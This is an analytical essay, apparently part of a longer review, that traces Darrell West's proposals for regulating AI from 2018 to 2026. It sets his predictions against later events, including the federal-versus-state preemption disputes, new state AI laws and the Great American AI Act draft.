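The idea for the advisory committee came from a bill in Congress, the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act. The committee would have studied matters such as bias, privacy, jobs and competitiveness. This was a modest request, since such a committee has no power over companies. The bill allowed it 540 days to report, but West and Allen wanted 180 because the field was moving so fast. Congress did not pass the bill. A law of January 2021 created a similar committee, which published its first annual report more than two years later, in May 2023.

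The main example of work with states and cities is New York. The city council first considered making companies publish the source code of algorithms that city agencies use. Officials feared this would slow innovation and drive vendors away, and the council settled for a task force to study the matter. West and Allen do not say which version they preferred. The task force reported in 2019, after several members complained that the city would not give them details of the systems it used.

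West and Allen cite a Harvard Business School study of bias on Airbnb, which found that hosts were about 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctly African American names. Here people discriminated rather than an algorithm, but the same laws could cover both. West and Allen add that Airbnb made its users give up the right to sue. An anti-discrimination law does little for people who cannot go to court, unless a public agency enforces it for them.

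West and Allen's recommendation on human oversight is their vaguest, because they mostly report other people's ideas. Oren Etzioni, who then headed a research institute in Seattle, proposed that AI obey the laws that apply to people, disclose that it is not human, and release confidential information only with the source's consent. West and Allen do not say which of these rules Congress should adopt.

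### The blueprint in *Turning Point*

In 2020 West told the Los Angeles Review of Books that privacy probably needs rules for all industries, because many businesses face similar issues and weak protection in one sector makes the others more vulnerable. The United States already had significant privacy rules for schools and health care, but not for online shopping and consumer apps. West preferred targeted rules for problems specific to one sector.

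West also wanted to "reimagine federalism", the division of power between Washington and the states. States license drivers and set many of the rules of the road, but West argued that a manufacturer cannot build one self-driving car for Montana and another for Illinois. He called for national standards five years before the question of whether federal law should override state AI laws became a major policy dispute.

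On the Lawfare Podcast, which Brookings rebroadcast, West called "who decides" a basic question in every sector. He said the country had left many decisions to private companies, and he wanted programmers, ethicists and social scientists to work on them together. His model was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that brings experts together to solve technical problems. Bringing experts together this way is a good way to get advice, but NIST's AI guidance is voluntary, so another agency would have to act when a company ignored it.

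The book's last chapter contains the policy blueprint. According to the Cato Institute review, West and Allen recommend that the government:

- require formal assessments of AI's impact
- restore the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995
- set up advisory boards on AI in federal agencies
- define when companies are liable, and reconsider the legal immunity of online platforms
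- use existing laws against privacy violations, discrimination and anticompetitive practices
- reduce bias through independent audits
- replace reliance on users' consent with rules on how companies share data
- give researchers computing power through a national "cloud"

In the August 2020 Brookings webinar, West said the impact assessments would apply to publicly financed AI that affects large numbers of people, such as millions. An organization would describe the likely effects on society and how it might reduce any harm. West compared the assessments to environmental impact statements, which require federal agencies to study the damage a project may do but not to choose the least harmful plan. An AI version could likewise inform the public without stopping a harmful system. It would also not cover products that companies finance themselves, including most leading chatbots.

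West also wanted programmers to annotate their code as they wrote it, so that others could see why they made important choices. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that AI needs more public scrutiny of "what takes place under the hood". Two years earlier, he and Allen had objected to governments cracking open black boxes, so he had become more willing to let outsiders examine how AI systems work. Annotation would explain less than he hoped, because a modern AI model gets most of its behavior from numbers it learns from data, which programmers don't choose individually.

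The Cato reviewer also doubted the book's advice that companies hire ethicists and set up internal review boards. The reviewer asked whether executives would treat the boards as more than advisory, and whether Americans would trust technology companies to choose the members.

### A new federal agency

In his 2023 commentary for Brookings, West mostly reports what others said at the Senate hearing. He was surprised that nearly all the lawmakers and witnesses, including those from industry, wanted companies to disclose more about their use of AI. Senators from both parties often called for tougher regulation, and several thought licenses would be useful for high-risk AI.

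West wants outside experts to test large language models and publish the results. He also writes that it "may be time" for a new agency with the technical knowledge to regulate AI. Without one, he expects a "Tower of Babel", with different rules for finance, health, transportation, education, housing and employment.

This is hard to reconcile with his view in 2020, when he favored targeted rules for problems in some of the same sectors. A single agency could write different rules for each sector, but West does not suggest this. He also does not explain what would happen to existing regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, which already reviews medical devices that use AI and knows far more about medicine than a general AI agency would.

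West's precedents for a new agency are the federal highway safety agency, which he traces to the spread of cars, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which he traces to radio and television. But Congress created the highway safety agency in 1970, more than sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T, and the FCC in 1934, before regular television broadcasting began in the United States. The examples show that Congress sometimes creates an agency for a new technology, but they give little reason to expect one soon.

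### The argument for a backlash

In his May 2025 commentary for Brookings, West argues that AI still needs "responsible regulation". By then the federal government had moved away from regulation, and West lists the technology industry's recent gains, including President Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI and the bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. He does not discuss whether a national rule would be better than state ones.

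West describes Biden's order as a set of guardrails on the federal government's own use of AI. He leaves out that it also required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Some of the guardrails survived the order's repeal. In April 2025 the Trump administration told federal agencies to assess the effects of their high-impact AI systems, a requirement close to what West and Allen proposed in 2020.

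West bases his prediction on what he calls a common "reform cycle". Promoters advertise the benefits of a new technology, such as cars, television or the internet. Problems build up, the public loses trust and calls for intervention, and politicians respond with new rules. Distrust also slows adoption, so West thinks companies should want to be open about AI's problems.

West's evidence that a backlash has begun is uneven. In a 2025 Heartland survey, 72 percent of American adults had concerns about AI, but people can have concerns about a technology and still not want new laws. His point about facial recognition is stronger, because researchers have found that many programs make more mistakes with non-white faces, although the gap varies greatly between programs. He also cites a data breach in Rhode Island that may have exposed the health data of hundreds of thousands of people. That was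 a conventional cyberattack on a state benefits system and shows little about AI. He counts the unpopularity of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which used AI in federal agencies, as part of the backlash, but many people disliked the team for its budget cuts and layoffs.

The larger problem is that public concern does not always lead to laws. Americans have worried about online privacy since the 1990s, but Congress had not passed a general privacy law when West wrote, so the internet fits the first half of his cycle better than the second.

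A speaker at the 2020 webinar, probably West, made a similar prediction that failed. He said that if Democrats won the presidency and both houses of Congress, there would be a national privacy law, and there could be new laws on competition and on bias in technology. Democrats controlled all three from January 2021, but Congress passed no national privacy law and no major law on competition or bias in the technology industry. The transcript attributes the prediction to Allen, but the next remarks also carry Allen's name and begin "Let me come in behind this as well", which suggests that someone else made the prediction.

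### Events since the prediction

In July 2025, about five weeks after West's commentary, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill, in line with his position. A later attempt to put preemption into the annual defense bill also failed, according to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*. These decisions preserved state rules without creating federal ones.

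Public opinion also still supports West's position. AP-NORC (October 2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, found that 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. This is better evidence than the Heartland survey because it shows that people object to the pace of AI, not just that they have concerns about it. It also supports West's claim that distrust of technology crosses party lines.

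State legislatures have passed most of the laws that respond to this distrust. They enacted almost 150 AI bills in 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Three large states now regulate developers of the most advanced models. California's law concerns openness about safety, New York's requires companies to report incidents and creates an oversight office, and Illinois's, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires independent audits.

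These laws only partly fit West's prediction. They deal mainly with severe risks from advanced models, while he wrote about privacy, bias and security breaches. Colorado's 2024 law was closer to his concerns, since it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado has since narrowed it. The GW Regulatory Studies Center attributes the narrowing to federal pressure, although the state had delayed the law before that pressure began.

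The strongest federal action came from the executive branch. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

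West expected reform to come from voters demanding protection and politicians responding with rules, but in this case officials used export controls to restrict a company's products without a new law. Export controls are mainly a national security tool and do not address biased facial recognition or stolen health records.

### One national rule or fifty state ones?

In November 2025 Trump called for one federal standard "instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to the Washington Legal Foundation's blog, WLF (2026). The practical argument for a single standard is that companies sell the same AI model across the country. If they follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, legislators in California or Illinois end up setting the rules for voters in Texas. West uses similar reasoning in his example of the self-driving car.

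The patchwork of state AI rules is smaller than the number of bills suggests. The Institute for Family Studies examined 276 state laws and found that only 33 of them, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also share definitions and core obligations, which makes it easier for a company to comply with all three. The institute still accepts that a carefully designed federal standard could be useful.

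Supporters of state laws also point out that states can protect people while Congress does nothing. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that both parties have strong reasons to support state laws, because everyone has an interest in protection from harmful products. Several Republicans have opposed preemption. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) named Representatives Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, who saw it as federal overreach, and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in September 2025 that Congress probably did not need to override all state AI laws yet, but that some federal steps made sense.

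After Congress refused to act, Trump signed an order in December 2025 that threatens to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws conflict with national policy. The Justice Department has also intervened in a case against Colorado's law. The privacy group EPIC contends that only Congress can displace state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) questions whether such an order is compatible with the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government. An agency can override state law if Congress has authorized it, but Congress has passed no general AI law that does this. A lasting national rule therefore probably needs a new statute.

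The most developed proposal is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models would have to disclose how they reduce risks, report safety incidents and submit to audits by federally licensed organizations. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers the draft stricter than the EU AI Act in one respect, because the European law lets manufacturers declare that their own products comply. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

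West has not assessed the draft in his main writings. It would require the kind of outside testing he called for in 2023, and it would replace state rules with federal ones, which the ten-year ban would not have done. His arguments therefore support the draft better than the ban. The draft's chances may have improved since the Democrats won the November midterms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election could bring a federal standard.

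### Has West changed his mind?

West's work in 2026 adds little to what is known of his views. In September he hosted a Brookings podcast episode about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, but Brookings attributes no opinion to him in its summary of the episode. Brookings also published a collection that month, *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (2026). In the summary, Brookings credits "scholars from across Brookings" without naming them, so it is unclear whether West contributed.

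Wheeler, one of West's two guests on the podcast, objected in October that Trump's agreement with AI companies leaves them free to define their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

The 2025 commentary remains the best guide to West's current position. His goals have barely changed since 2018, when he already wanted to reduce bias, protect consumers and make AI more transparent. He changed his mind about methods, first coming to support more outside scrutiny of how AI systems work and then suggesting a new regulator. His view of innovation shifted mostly in emphasis. In 2018 he warned that strict rules would slow it, while in the 2020 webinar he said a government that failed to act would slow it too. The beginnings of that argument are in the 2018 report, where he and Allen wrote that extending discrimination law would help "build confidence" in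 AI.
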